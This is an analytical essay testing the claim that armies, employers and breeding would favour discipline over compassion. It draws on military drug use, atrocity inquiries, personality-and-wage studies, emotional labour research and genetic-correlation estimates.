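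In September 2026 Hegseth announced a different test, for colonels and Navy captains who hope to become generals and admirals. Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) describes written problems and wargames, some against an AI-powered opponent, that measure planning, decisions and leadership in simulated combat. The first officers will take it between February and June 2027, and the Pentagon has not decided how much it will count. The test does not replace the cancelled programme, because it covers a higher rank than battalion command. None of the formats described includes asking an officer's subordinates about him. Within two years, the US military has moved from a process that could detect cruelty towards one that tests tactical skill. This shift came from a change of political leadership, and nobody had shown that considerate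 commanders fought badly.

### Drugs against sleep

Armies have also tried to change the people they already have. In the spring and early summer of 1940, the German army and air force received about 35 million tablets of methamphetamine, mostly under the brand name Pervitin, so that tank crews and pilots could go without sleep. British and American forces issued a related drug, amphetamine. In *Medical Science and the Military*, Nicolas Rasmussen (2011) found that Allied scientists never produced solid evidence that amphetamine improved the performance of tired men. Officers adopted it largely because it raised morale and made men more confident and aggressive.

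Rasmussen found that armed forces chose a drug for its effect on temperament, which is closer to Harari's fear than the usual story about fatigue. But an aggressive soldier is not necessarily a disciplined one, and that difference was central to the clearest modern case.

The US Air Force continued to give pilots dextroamphetamine, known as "go pills". Emonson and Vanderbeek (1995) surveyed 464 fighter pilots about the 1991 Gulf War and found that 57% had taken it at least once. In April 2002, two American F-16 pilots who had taken the pills were flying a long night patrol near Kandahar, Afghanistan. One of them, Major Harry Schmidt, saw gunfire on the ground and asked permission to fire his cannon. A controller told him to hold fire. Shortly afterwards, Schmidt said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb. The gunfire had come from Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak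 Farm. The bomb killed four of them and wounded eight.

Schmidt's lawyers argued that the pills might have impaired his judgement. Military investigators blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline and weak leadership in their unit, and did not count the pills among the causes. In 2004 the Air Force reprimanded Schmidt for arrogance and lack of discipline. The Air Force had its own reasons to clear a drug it issued, and no investigator could have established how Schmidt would have behaved without it. But the Canadians would have lived if he had been more obedient, so the case cannot be evidence that the drug made a pilot too disciplined. Nobody had reason to ask whether it made him less compassionate, since he thought he was under attack.

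The Air Force described the pills as voluntary, but it warned pilots in the consent form that their commander could declare them unfit to fly if they refused the drug when a mission seemed to call for it. Pilots who wanted to keep flying therefore had a strong reason to sign. This kind of pressure can spread enhancement without anyone ordering it, and it would work equally well for a drug with worse side effects.

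Several armed forces have since turned to modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, and the US Air Force approved it for some long missions in the 2000s. It keeps people awake but lifts mood less than amphetamine does, which suggests that air forces now mainly want wakefulness. Field experience can't show whether either drug affects concern for others, because war changes so much else at the same time, but laboratory trials are better able to test this.

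### Drugs against memory

A drug that dulled guilt would threaten sensitivity more directly than one that postponed sleep. The usual candidate is propranolol, a common heart medicine that blocks some of the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, hormones that help strengthen emotional memories. In 2002 Roger Pitman and colleagues published a small trial in which they gave propranolol to emergency patients within hours of a frightening event such as a car crash, hoping to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. The patients would still remember the event, but perhaps with less terror.

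In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, warned that people might use such drugs to dull their distress at their own shameful acts, and would then misjudge what they had done. An infantryman who lies awake over a farmhouse that his section shelled, for example, might have slept if a medic had given him propranolol that evening. He might also have been less troubled by the order to shell the next one.

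Michael Henry, Jennifer Fishman and Stuart Youngner (2007) replied that the Council had exaggerated what the drug does. It leaves the facts of a memory in place, and a man crippled by flashbacks is in a poor position to think about his responsibilities. The infantryman could know that shelling the farmhouse was wrong without reliving it every night. Their reply depends largely on whether moral judgement can last without painful feeling. Trials of propranolol do not settle that, because they have mostly measured the symptoms of a disorder, not what patients think they owe to others.

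So far, propranolol also seems too weak for the purpose. Laura McGhee and colleagues (2009) compared burned American service members who had received the drug in hospital with similar patients who had not, and found that post-traumatic stress disorder was about equally common in both groups. Later trials, in which patients took the drug shortly before recalling an old trauma, have had mixed results. There is no public evidence that any army gives soldiers propranolol to prevent guilt. The possibility still deserves attention because an army could easily introduce the drug as earlier medical treatment, without anyone having to propose making soldiers callous.

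### Augmentation plans and "super-soldiers"

Military planners have written about far more ambitious enhancements than armies have put into practice. In 2021 the British Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' planning office published *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, a study of long-term possibilities that neither government adopted as policy. It proposes thinking of the person as a "platform", the military term for a ship or aircraft to which engineers add equipment. It reviews drugs, exoskeletons, brain interfaces and genetic modification, and argues that defence cannot wait for others to settle the ethics.

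The word "platform" fits Harari's warning. But the same study also discussed moral enhancement as a distant possibility, on the grounds that people evolved to care about their kin and the near future, and that this may no longer be enough when actions have global effects. This is speculation, but it would be odd to include it in a defence document if armies had no use for wider concern for others. France's military ethics committee accepted research on augmented soldiers in 2020 but set limits on it.

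In September 2026 War on the Rocks, an American defence website, compared what the US Army has fielded with what military researchers are proposing, and found current capabilities "relatively modest". Its examples were night vision, sensors that track a soldier's health, and freeze-dried plasma for treating the wounded. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative work for the Pentagon, is studying brain stimulation from outside the skull to limit the effects of lost sleep. It has also explored brain-machine interfaces for working with drones, and has put out proposals to change how genes operate without permanently altering DNA and to build red blood cells that would release helpful compounds under stress. None of these projects is meant to make soldiers more obedient or less kind, though some might do so by accident.

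Annett, Shook and Giordano (2025), in *Re-constructing and Construing the Warfighter*, argue that the effect is built in. They describe the enhanced fighter as "more compliant, less interruptible" as well as more capable. Exhaustion now forces a soldier to pause, which gives him a chance to wonder what he is doing, and fear or disgust may make him hesitate. If technology removes these interruptions, it may also remove some of his second thoughts. This is a philosophical argument for a new framework in military ethics, and it would need measurements to support it as a claim about real soldiers. Enhancement could also have the opposite effect. Tired people make worse decisions in most kinds of work, so a soldier who has slept, or whose device has spared him the worst effects of not sleeping, may be more likely to notice that someone at a window is a child.

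The most dramatic claims concern China. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that China had tested members of its armed forces in the hope of developing biologically enhanced soldiers. He gave no details. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, set up by the US Congress, raised the prospect of genetically enhanced Chinese "super-soldiers" in a report urging heavy American investment in biotechnology. The report did not identify a unit, an experiment on soldiers or a genetic change that would produce such soldiers.

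Chinese officers have written about biotechnology as a future field of warfare. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2023 that Chinese military scientists had put a gene from the tardigrade, a tiny and very hardy animal, into human embryonic stem cells, which then survived radiation better. The experiment was done only on cells, and it concerned resistance to radiation, not discipline. An army that edited embryos tomorrow would also wait about 18 years for its first recruits. Claims that China is building such soldiers matter mainly for their effect on rivals. If American officials believe them, they have a reason to start their own programme, which is the distrust that Harari described at Davos.

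### Does an army need compassion?

Officers have sometimes seen reluctance to kill as a practical problem. The American military historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of riflemen fired their weapons in a typical action, partly because they had been brought up not to kill. The US Army acted on his account and replaced bullseyes in training with man-shaped targets that popped up without warning, so that soldiers would fire by reflex. These targets come nearer to deliberately suppressing sensitivity than anything in the Army's drug policy. Roger Spiller (1988) later found no sign that Marshall had collected his figures systematically, so the true size of the problem is unknown.

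The argument for compassionate soldiers is that soldiers must tell fighters from civilians, stop shooting when someone surrenders, and refuse plainly criminal orders. On 16 March 1968 American infantrymen killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, many of them on the orders of Lieutenant William Calley. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, was moved by the sight of bodies in a ditch and did what military law required. He landed between the soldiers and a group of civilians, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the civilians flown out. His angry report to his superiors helped to stop the killing.

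Wrongdoing also harms the people who take part in it. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans, used the term "moral injury" for the harm that follows when someone in authority betrays what is right. Brett Litz and colleagues (2009) widened the term to cover soldiers who do, witness or fail to prevent things that violate their own deep beliefs. In a study of 2,797 American soldiers back from Iraq, Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) found that 40% reported killing someone or being responsible for a death. These soldiers had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, drank more harmfully, and had more trouble with anger and relationships, even after the researchers accounted for how much combat the soldiers had seen. The study did not separate lawful from unlawful killing, so it is stronger evidence about the effects of killing in general than about the effects of wrongdoing.

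Moral injury could equally give a general reason to want soldiers without a conscience, though advocates of moral judgement often cite it as proof that armies cannot do without one. If the army is losing experienced sergeants to guilt, he can avoid giving orders that cause it, or he can look for recruits who don't feel guilt and drugs that dull it. Either way, he can treat soldiers' distress as a loss to the army. Avoiding such orders is better for the army only if soldiers who feel no guilt would cause worse problems, such as massacres that turn a population against it.

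Evidence on how units behave suggests that compassion may help prevent soldiers from mistreating civilians, but that it is not the only safeguard. In 2006 a US Army mental health team surveyed soldiers and Marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating them, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger or signs of a mental health problem were about twice as likely to have done so. An army that wants decent conduct therefore has a reason to look after its soldiers' mental health, which is different from wanting them to suffer for what they have done.

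Training helps too. Christopher Warner and colleagues (2011) studied an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders used film clips to discuss battlefield ethics with their soldiers. Afterwards, fewer soldiers reported mistreating civilians, and more said they would report a comrade who did. The study had no comparison group, and the soldiers may only have learned which answers were expected. If the effect was real, the brigade improved its soldiers' behaviour in a few months by having respected leaders explain the rules, without recruiting kinder people.

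Armies also value an even narrower form of care, which is loyalty to comrades. Soldiers depend on each other for their lives, so an army has good reason to value one who will crawl out under fire to fetch a wounded friend. That same soldier may be indifferent to everyone else. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz (1948) drew on Allied interrogations of German prisoners during the Second World War and concluded that the Germans had kept fighting for a criminal regime much more out of attachment to their immediate comrades than out of Nazi belief. Loyalty can also shield crimes. The same survey in Iraq found that only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

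Major General Paul Brereton's inquiry into Australia's special forces in Afghanistan found that the two safeguards had failed together. In 2020 it reported credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. It found that some patrol commanders had ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner to get their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". These soldiers were among the most carefully selected and trained in the country. The juniors obeyed, their comrades kept quiet, and the official reports described lawful combat, so the units' records looked excellent for years.

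Armies have strong practical reasons to want soldiers who follow the laws of war and look after one another, but weaker reasons to want compassion for strangers. Compassion becomes indispensable when the rules fail because a commander gives a criminal order or a whole patrol lies about a crime. Such moments are rare, armies cannot include them in a selection test, and a soldier who acts well in one may embarrass the people who decide his career. In 1970 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee wanted the Army to prosecute Thompson for turning his guns on American troops at My Lai. In 1998 the Army awarded him the Soldier's Medal for his actions there.

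## What employers pay for

Companies are a second test of the premise that sensitivity contributes little to what organisations measure. They employ far more people than armies do, and their workers can usually leave, so employers have to pay for the traits they want. Wages and job ratings are therefore a rough guide to what different traits are worth to a firm.

### Traits that make workers easier to direct

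Economists usually explain wages by skill. Bowles, Gintis and Osborne argued in *Incentive-Enhancing Preferences* (2001) that employers also pay for traits that make workers easier to motivate, even if those traits don't make them more capable.

An employment contract can fix how many hours someone works but not how hard she tries, because nobody could prove it in court. In Bowles and colleagues' model, the employer makes the job worth more than the worker could expect elsewhere, checks on her imperfectly, and dismisses her if he catches her slacking. She raises her effort until one more bit of it costs her as much as it gains her:

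cost of a little more effort = (v − z) × the resulting fall in her risk of dismissal

Here v is what the job is worth to her, including future pay, and z is what her prospects would be worth if she lost it.

Suppose a clerk's job is worth £6,000 more to her than the alternative, and slacking would raise her risk of dismissal by five percentage points. She would need £250 to make up for the tiredness of working hard, but slacking would cost her £300 on average, so she works hard. A colleague with the same skills is a fatalist, who thinks his actions have little effect on what happens to him. He believes slacking raises his risk by only two points, so he expects to lose only £120 and slacks. To change his mind, the employer would have to make the job worth £12,500 more than the alternative. Hiring people like the first clerk is cheaper, even at a somewhat higher wage, and if other firms can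 recognise such people, they will bid that wage up.

Patience and shame at being out of work have the same effect as a sense of control. A patient worker gives more weight to the future pay she would lose if dismissed, and shame makes dismissal worse. These traits all belong to discipline in a broad sense, and none requires a lack of compassion. Compassion can also make someone work harder at any wage, as with a care assistant who can't bear to leave a resident hungry. It makes her harder to direct only when her manager wants her to leave that resident and work elsewhere.

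Bowles and colleagues relied mainly on Osborne's analysis of two surveys that recorded people's traits before they started work. Among young American women, those who were one standard deviation more fatalistic earned 6.7% less, after Osborne accounted for schooling, IQ, experience, children and family background. (Someone one standard deviation above average on a trait has more of it than about 84% of people.) The British survey included observers' reports on how children behaved at school at age 11. Osborne used the children's backgrounds to predict whether they would enter high-status or low-status jobs, then compared their adult wages.

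| Group | One standard deviation more aggressive | One standard deviation more withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Men, high-status jobs | +14.5% | −16.7% |
| Men, low-status jobs | −9.0% | −14.9% |
| Women, high-status jobs | −7.2% | +6.0% |
| Women, low-status jobs | −5.2% | −5.6% |

The figures for women in low-status jobs were not statistically reliable. Among men, aggression in boyhood predicted higher earnings in high-status jobs and lower earnings in low-status ones. If employers want obedience, they seem to want it mainly from the people who take orders. But a boy who fought at school did not necessarily lack compassion, and we cannot tell from wages alone whether employers were paying for motivation or for some skill that came with it.

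Bowles and Gintis found a similar preference at a New York high school. In *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976), they reported that teachers there gave better grades to dependable and persevering pupils than to others with the same test scores, and worse grades to creative and independent ones. This fits Harari's warning about artistic sensitivity better than the wage data does, though it comes from a single school.

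### Discipline, kindness and job performance

Pay depends partly on bargaining, so job performance ratings are a more direct guide to what a firm gains from a trait. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a correlation of 0.21 between conscientiousness and job performance, down from the previous standard estimate of 0.31. Earlier researchers had adjusted their results upwards because employers can rate only the people they hire, who differ from one another less than applicants do. That adjustment suits studies that tested applicants, but about 80% of the studies had tested existing staff, for whom it was usually far too large. *Big five personality traits and performance*, a synthesis of more than 50 earlier reviews, gives a correlation of 0.20.

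A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the differences in performance. The correlation for agreeableness is 0.10. For questionnaires specifically about behaviour at work, the two correlations were closer, at 0.25 and 0.19. Sackett and colleagues also list a correlation of 0.30 for questionnaires on emotional intelligence, though these tend to mix empathy with self-control and sociability. On these figures, an employer who hired the less kind of two equally conscientious applicants would, on average, get slightly worse performance.

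An employer who tries to select disciplined people may not get them. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, compared matched studies and found that personality tests predicted performance with a correlation of 0.27 when little depended on the answers, but only 0.12 when people were trying to get a job. They attribute the difference to faking. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, point out that if a firm has three vacancies and 100 applicants, and just three exaggerate enough to come top, everyone it hires has a false score. They found a somewhat lower correlation for applicants than for existing staff, 0.14 against 0.18, but the difference could be chance, since only about 12% of the studies had followed real applicants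 into the job.

Firms also have little reason to want as much discipline as possible. According to Temple University's *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations*, In-Sue Oh and colleagues found that performance stops rising at extremely high levels of conscientiousness.

### Why agreeable people earn less

The wage evidence looks worse for kind people. *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) compared people's incomes with how agreeable they said they were in three large American surveys. The Wall Street Journal reported that less agreeable men earned about 18% more than agreeable men, or $9,772 a year, while less agreeable women earned about 5% more than agreeable women, or $1,828.

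Those gaps are between people who differ widely in agreeableness. The statistician Thomas Lumley pointed out in StatsChat's *More mean than average* (2011) that the 18% compares a man one standard deviation below the average with one a standard deviation above it, and only about one pair of men in six differ by that much. Agreeableness explained between 1% and 3.5% of the variation in income. More educated people also rated themselves as less agreeable, and the surveys recorded education only roughly. Lumley also suggested that well-paid people may be more willing to admit that they are not nice.

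Reviews of many studies give smaller figures. In *The Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings*, Vella (2023) combined 52 studies and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results.

| Trait | Correlation with job performance (Sackett and colleagues) | Earnings for one standard deviation more (Vella) | The same, corrected for publication bias |
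|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | +1.6% | +0.6% |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | −1.7% | −0.8% |
| Openness | 0.06 | +1.9% | +1.5% |

After the correction, the premium for conscientiousness is too small to distinguish from zero. Openness, the trait that includes responsiveness to art, has the largest premium of the three, which fits poorly with Harari's claim about artistic sensitivity. But openness also includes curiosity about ideas, and employers may be paying for that part of the trait. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2022) found that the link between openness and earnings was weaker in studies that accounted for intelligence and education.

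Discipline also pays much better in some groups than it does on average. The economist Miriam Gensowski studied Americans who had scored about 140 or more on childhood IQ tests. Men who were one standard deviation more conscientious earned 16.7% more over their lives, according to the Daily Herald's *How your personality traits affect your paycheck*.

The low pay in caring jobs does not seem to fully explain why kind people earn less. Alderotti and colleagues found that the pay penalty was, if anything, larger in studies that compared people in similar work. Judge and colleagues likewise found no sign that disagreeable people earned more by getting into higher-status or more complex jobs. *The truth about nice guys, mean girls, and pay* (Fradera, 2012) reports that disagreeable people cared more about money and less about close relationships, and suggests that agreeable people may give way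 in pay negotiations.

If agreeable people earn less because of how they bargain, a firm that cares only about profit should want to hire more of them, since it gets slightly better work for less money. But an agreeable worker would earn more by becoming tougher. So the wage gap gives more reason to expect ambitious workers to become tougher than to expect employers to select tough people.

Judge and colleagues also found some direct evidence of selection. They asked students to choose people for a management fast track from descriptions that differed only in words such as "modest" and "immodest". The students favoured the disagreeable candidates, much more strongly when the candidates were men. Salary negotiation can't explain this preference. But the candidates were imaginary, and the students had no results to judge them by.

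### Choosing chief executives

In *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (2012), Steven Kaplan, Mark Klebanov and Morten Sorensen studied 316 people whom investors were considering as chief executives of companies backed by private equity or venture capital. A consulting firm had interviewed each candidate for several hours and graded about 30 characteristics, from speed and persistence to listening and respect for others.

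Candidates differed mostly in two ways. Some were better at nearly everything, which the researchers called general ability. Candidates also varied in whether they were stronger in execution, which included efficiency and persistence, or in dealing with people. Companies later did better under chief executives who had more general ability and were stronger in execution than in dealing with people.

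This is the best evidence in business for Harari's premise, since getting things done is close to discipline. But candidates with high general ability tended to score well on listening and respect too. The result favours a leader whose drive exceeds her people skills, though she may have plenty of both. The companies were also unusual. Their investors typically wanted quick improvement before a sale, so a leader who wore out her staff might look successful for a few years.

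Boards, however, seem to prefer candidates who are good with people. In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) used 2,603 assessments of candidates for senior posts and found that those with better interpersonal skills were more likely to get the job they were being considered for. Either boards know something about good leadership that the earlier performance data missed, or they overrate people who are pleasant to interview.

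### The growing demand for social skill

The economist David Deming makes the most serious case that markets reward sensitivity in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017). He found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs that needed mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Comparing two generations of young workers, he also found that social skills added much more to earnings in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s.

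Deming explained this with a model of teamwork. Two colleagues can produce more if each does the tasks they are relatively good at and they exchange the results, but arranging the exchange takes time. Social skill reduces that time. It became more valuable because computers took over routine tasks, and more of the remaining work involves adjusting to other people.

The same trend appears at the top of companies. In *The Demand for Executive Skills* (2021), Stephen Hansen, Tejas Ramdas, Raffaella Sadun and Joseph Fuller analysed thousands of job descriptions that firms wrote when searching for senior executives. References to social skills became more common between 2000 and 2017, especially in large firms and those that depend heavily on information. A job description is weaker evidence than a wage because it takes little effort to write, but firms had little reason to mislead the recruiters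 they were paying.

AI has since taken over much analytical work, which should push further in the same direction if work with people is harder to automate. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford had 1,500 American workers and a panel of AI experts rate 844 work tasks. Analysing information is among the best-paid skills today, but it ranked lower on the need for human involvement, while skills such as training and communicating with others ranked higher. These ratings are a forecast based on opinion and don't show that wages have changed. In an experiment by Ben Weidmann, Yixian Xu and David Deming (2025), people led teams of humans and teams of AI agents. People who led one kind of team well usually led the other well too, and these leaders asked more questions and scored higher on tests of social intelligence. So some of the skills that help in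 managing people may also help in managing AI agents.

AI may also reduce what employers pay for warmth. Alastair Howcroft and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared answers to patients from chatbots and from health professionals, and in 13 of them readers judged the chatbots more empathetic. The studies compared written text, and it is easy to seem more empathetic than a tired doctor typing between appointments. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated the same AI-written reply as less empathetic when they believed a machine had sent it. People value sympathy partly because they believe somebody means it, and this may protect human carers even if a machine's replies are better worded.

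### Displayed warmth and compassion

None of these studies measured compassion. Deming classified jobs by how much they call for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and awareness of other people's reactions. He compared the two generations of workers using questions about how outgoing they were. A good fraudster has all these skills. He notices that a widow is lonely and makes her feel understood so that he can take her savings.

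In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild defined emotional labour as managing one's feelings, for a wage, to produce a display that other people can see. She studied flight attendants at Delta Air Lines, whose trainers taught them to smile as if they meant it and to treat the cabin as their own living room. She also studied debt collectors, whose bosses wanted them to be suspicious and sometimes harsh. Both kinds of employer paid workers to control their feelings, whether the job called for kindness or harshness.

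Hochschild distinguished two ways of doing this work. In surface acting, the attendant is annoyed but puts on a smile. In deep acting, she tries to change the feeling, for example by imagining that a rude passenger has just lost a relative. She may end up feeling real sympathy for him, so commercial warmth need not be fake. Firms also have some reason to prefer deep acting. Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe (2011) combined the results of 95 studies and found that surface acting was linked to exhaustion, while deep acting was linked to happier customers and much less strain.

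Firms can train and score displays of empathy as well as efficiency, because a supervisor can hear a friendly tone. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI system that suggested replies during their chats with customers. Its developers had trained it on the best agents' work and taught it to favour replies that expressed empathy. Agents with the system resolved 15% more problems an hour, and their customers wrote more politely and asked for a manager less often. Here the display of empathy helped the firm and its agents, and it didn't depend on how much the agents cared.

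### The agent and the fee

Employees who display warmth usually behave the same way as those who feel compassion, so they are hard to tell apart until kindness costs the firm money. Suppose a bank charges a man £30 for going £12 overdrawn while he was in hospital. He rings the bank, and the agent who answers wants to waive the fee. The bank scores her on call length, tone, callers' ratings and how much money she gives away.

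If the man is worth £400 to the bank in future years, and refusing to waive the fee would make him ten percentage points more likely to leave, refusing costs the bank £40 on average. Waiving the fee leaves it £10 better off. An agent who waives it out of compassion also serves the bank's interest, but a program that knew only the man's account history could have made the same decision.

Now suppose the caller is poor and no other bank will take him. He is worth only £100 to the bank, and a refusal raises the chance that he leaves by one percentage point, so waiving the £30 fee saves the bank only £1 on average. He needs the money more than the first caller, but the bank has almost no commercial reason to help him. It would prefer the agent to express sympathy and keep the fee. She could do this well enough to earn full marks for tone, and he might give her a good rating.

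The bank could still profit from letting her help him. Agents who spend all day refusing people they pity may resign. If replacing an agent costs £3,000, and an allowance of £40 a month for waiving fees reduces the chance that she leaves in a given year by 20 percentage points, the allowance costs £480 a year and saves £600. Some firms give staff this kind of freedom. Ritz-Carlton hotels, for example, have long let employees spend up to $2,000 on a guest without asking a manager, although their guests are mostly profitable customers. Even so, a bank run only for profit will stop raising the allowance once further increases cost more than they save, and an agent who has used hers up will still have to refuse poor callers she pities.

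The agent's compassion is not always a better guide than the bank's rules. She is giving away the bank's money, and she may give it to callers who tell their stories well and refuse those who are shy or angry. A rule that cancelled fees for anyone in hospital would treat them all alike. But somebody has to notice that the bank needs such a rule, and an agent who is troubled by these calls is more likely to report the problem than one who has only been trained to sound troubled.

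Whether she can remain kind and keep her job therefore depends largely on how the bank treats the money she gives away. She can do both if it ignores small waivers or counts them as part of good service. If it ranks agents by how little they waive and dismisses those who give away the most, it goes beyond neglecting compassion and removes the agents who act on it.

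## Whether more discipline means less compassion

A bank that dismisses agents for waiving too many fees removes compassionate people directly. Most organisations instead choose or train people for discipline and ignore compassion. Harari's argument holds only if compassion declines even then. Whether it does depends on how the two traits are linked. Part of that link may be inherited, and animal breeders have a formula for that part.

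### How choosing one trait moves another

When breeders choose parents by one trait, X, a second trait, Y, may change as well. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for this correlated response:

CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_Y

- i is the intensity of selection, meaning how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above average on X. If breeders choose the top tenth, i is about 1.755.
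- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genetic differences.
- r_G is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the genetic influences that raise X also tend to raise Y, and negative if they tend to lower it.
- σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y.

Part of the chosen parents' advantage on X comes from upbringing and luck, which they can't pass on through their genes. Multiplying i by h_X leaves the genetic part. Multiplying that by r_G gives the parents' genetic advantage or disadvantage on Y, and multiplying by h_Y and σ_Y converts it into a visible change in the next generation. Every term except the genetic correlation, r_G, is positive, so Y rises if r_G is positive and falls if it is negative.

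Suppose a tyrant allowed only the most disciplined tenth of men and women to have children. Let both traits have a heritability of 0.4, which is within the range of 30% to 60% that Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, report from studies of twins and families. Let both also have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The children's discipline would then average about 57. Their compassion would depend on r_G:

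| Genetic correlation | Change in compassion, in standard deviations | Children's average compassion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.21 | 47.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| +0.2 | +0.14 | 51.4 |

Even with the negative correlation, compassion would fall only a little in one generation. The average child would be less compassionate than about 58% of the parents' generation, instead of 50%. Five generations of the same policy would take well over a century and, if nothing else changed, would lower average compassion by a full standard deviation, enough to make society very different. Rauw and colleagues note that the response to selection doesn't continue indefinitely, and that genetic correlations are hard to estimate and differ between populations.

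When an employer chooses among applicants, the observed correlation between discipline and compassion matters, whether or not the traits are inherited. If that correlation is +0.2, the most disciplined tenth of applicants will on average be about 0.35 standard deviations more compassionate than applicants as a whole. If it is −0.3, they will be about half a standard deviation less compassionate. These shifts are larger than the ones from breeding because none of the effect is lost in passing the traits on to children.

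### The correlations in people

Conscientious people tend to describe themselves as agreeable too. Dimitri van der Linden and colleagues (2010) combined 212 samples and estimated the correlation at 0.43 after correcting for measurement error, while some older estimates were in the 0.20s. Park, Wiernik and colleagues found in 2020 that the correlation depends heavily on who does the rating and which questionnaire is used. Part of it probably arises because people who want to look good claim to be both hard-working and kind.

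Harari also expects organisations to favour intelligence. In a large synthesis, Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022) found that intelligence correlates at about 0.20 with openness, which includes aesthetic feeling, and hardly at all with conscientiousness or agreeableness.

Geneticists can estimate the inherited links from DNA. They test which of millions of common genetic variants go with each trait, then compare the patterns for different traits. In *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues (2024) combined data on about 250,000 people, mostly American military veterans, for each of conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness. An earlier study, *GWAS meta-analysis reveals novel loci and genetic correlates for general cognitive function* (2017), did the same for intelligence. The last column below applies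 the formula to the correlations from these studies, again with heritabilities of 0.4 and the top tenth as parents.

| Trait chosen | Other trait | Genetic correlation | Predicted change in the other trait, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | Openness | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Intelligence | Openness | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Intelligence | Conscientiousness | +0.10 | +0.07 |

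The correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2017 study's estimate for intelligence and agreeableness is unusable because it was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. As a rough substitute, Gupta and colleagues found that genetic influences on staying longer in education overlapped with those on openness, but hardly at all with those on agreeableness or conscientiousness.

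These figures are evidence against Harari's warning. A programme that bred people for discipline and intelligence would, if anything, make them slightly kinder and noticeably more open. It would produce his "race of humans" only if somebody also selected against compassion.

The evidence has some serious weaknesses. People rated themselves in these studies, so part of the genetic correlation may reflect an inherited tendency to give flattering answers. The questionnaires in the veterans' database were also very short. Agreeableness covers trust and politeness as well as compassion. Schwaba and colleagues note that few researchers have run genome studies on the narrower traits within agreeableness and conscientiousness, so the genetic link between compassion and perseverance, for example, is still unknown.

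More data has not removed these difficulties. In September 2026 Michigan State University (2026) announced that an international consortium had linked more than 1,200 genetic variants to the Big Five. According to Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*, the consortium had data on roughly 600,000 people for each trait except neuroticism, for which it had over 1.1 million. Schwaba and colleagues, who reviewed the consortium's results, report that the variants linked to a trait were much the same across regions, age groups and questionnaires. Agreeableness was the exception, with an average correlation between groups of 0.72, compared with 0.90 for the other traits. One possible reason is that cultures disagree about what counts as disagreeable. Their hypothetical example is sarcasm, which might offend Americans more than Britons. Breeding people for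 agreeableness might therefore produce somewhat different results in different countries.

A population can also be conscientious and agreeable and still behave badly. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) gave personality questionnaires to 66 people who had earlier taken part in a mock television game show based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The host had told them to give another contestant electric shocks, which were fake. People who were more conscientious or more agreeable had generally gone on to stronger shocks. The sample was small, but the result makes sense if agreeable people dislike refusing a host in person. An army that recruited such people might get soldiers who were usually kind but would hurt others if an officer ordered it.

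### Chickens, cows and caged hens

The best evidence that selection for a few profitable traits can damage other traits comes from farm animals. According to Rauw and colleagues' review, meat chickens grew by 21 grams a day in 1965 and 45 grams a day in 1996, mostly because of breeding. In one comparison, 9.7% of birds from a 1991 commercial strain died within six weeks, compared with 2.2% of birds from a line that went back to 1957. Nearly half of the commercial birds had a leg bone disorder that was rare in the older line. The two strains came from different populations, so breeding for growth may not explain the whole difference.

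Turkeys bred for weight were also more fearful than unselected ones. Chickens bred for weight ate almost as much as their stomachs could hold, apparently because selection had damaged the part of the brain that signals fullness.

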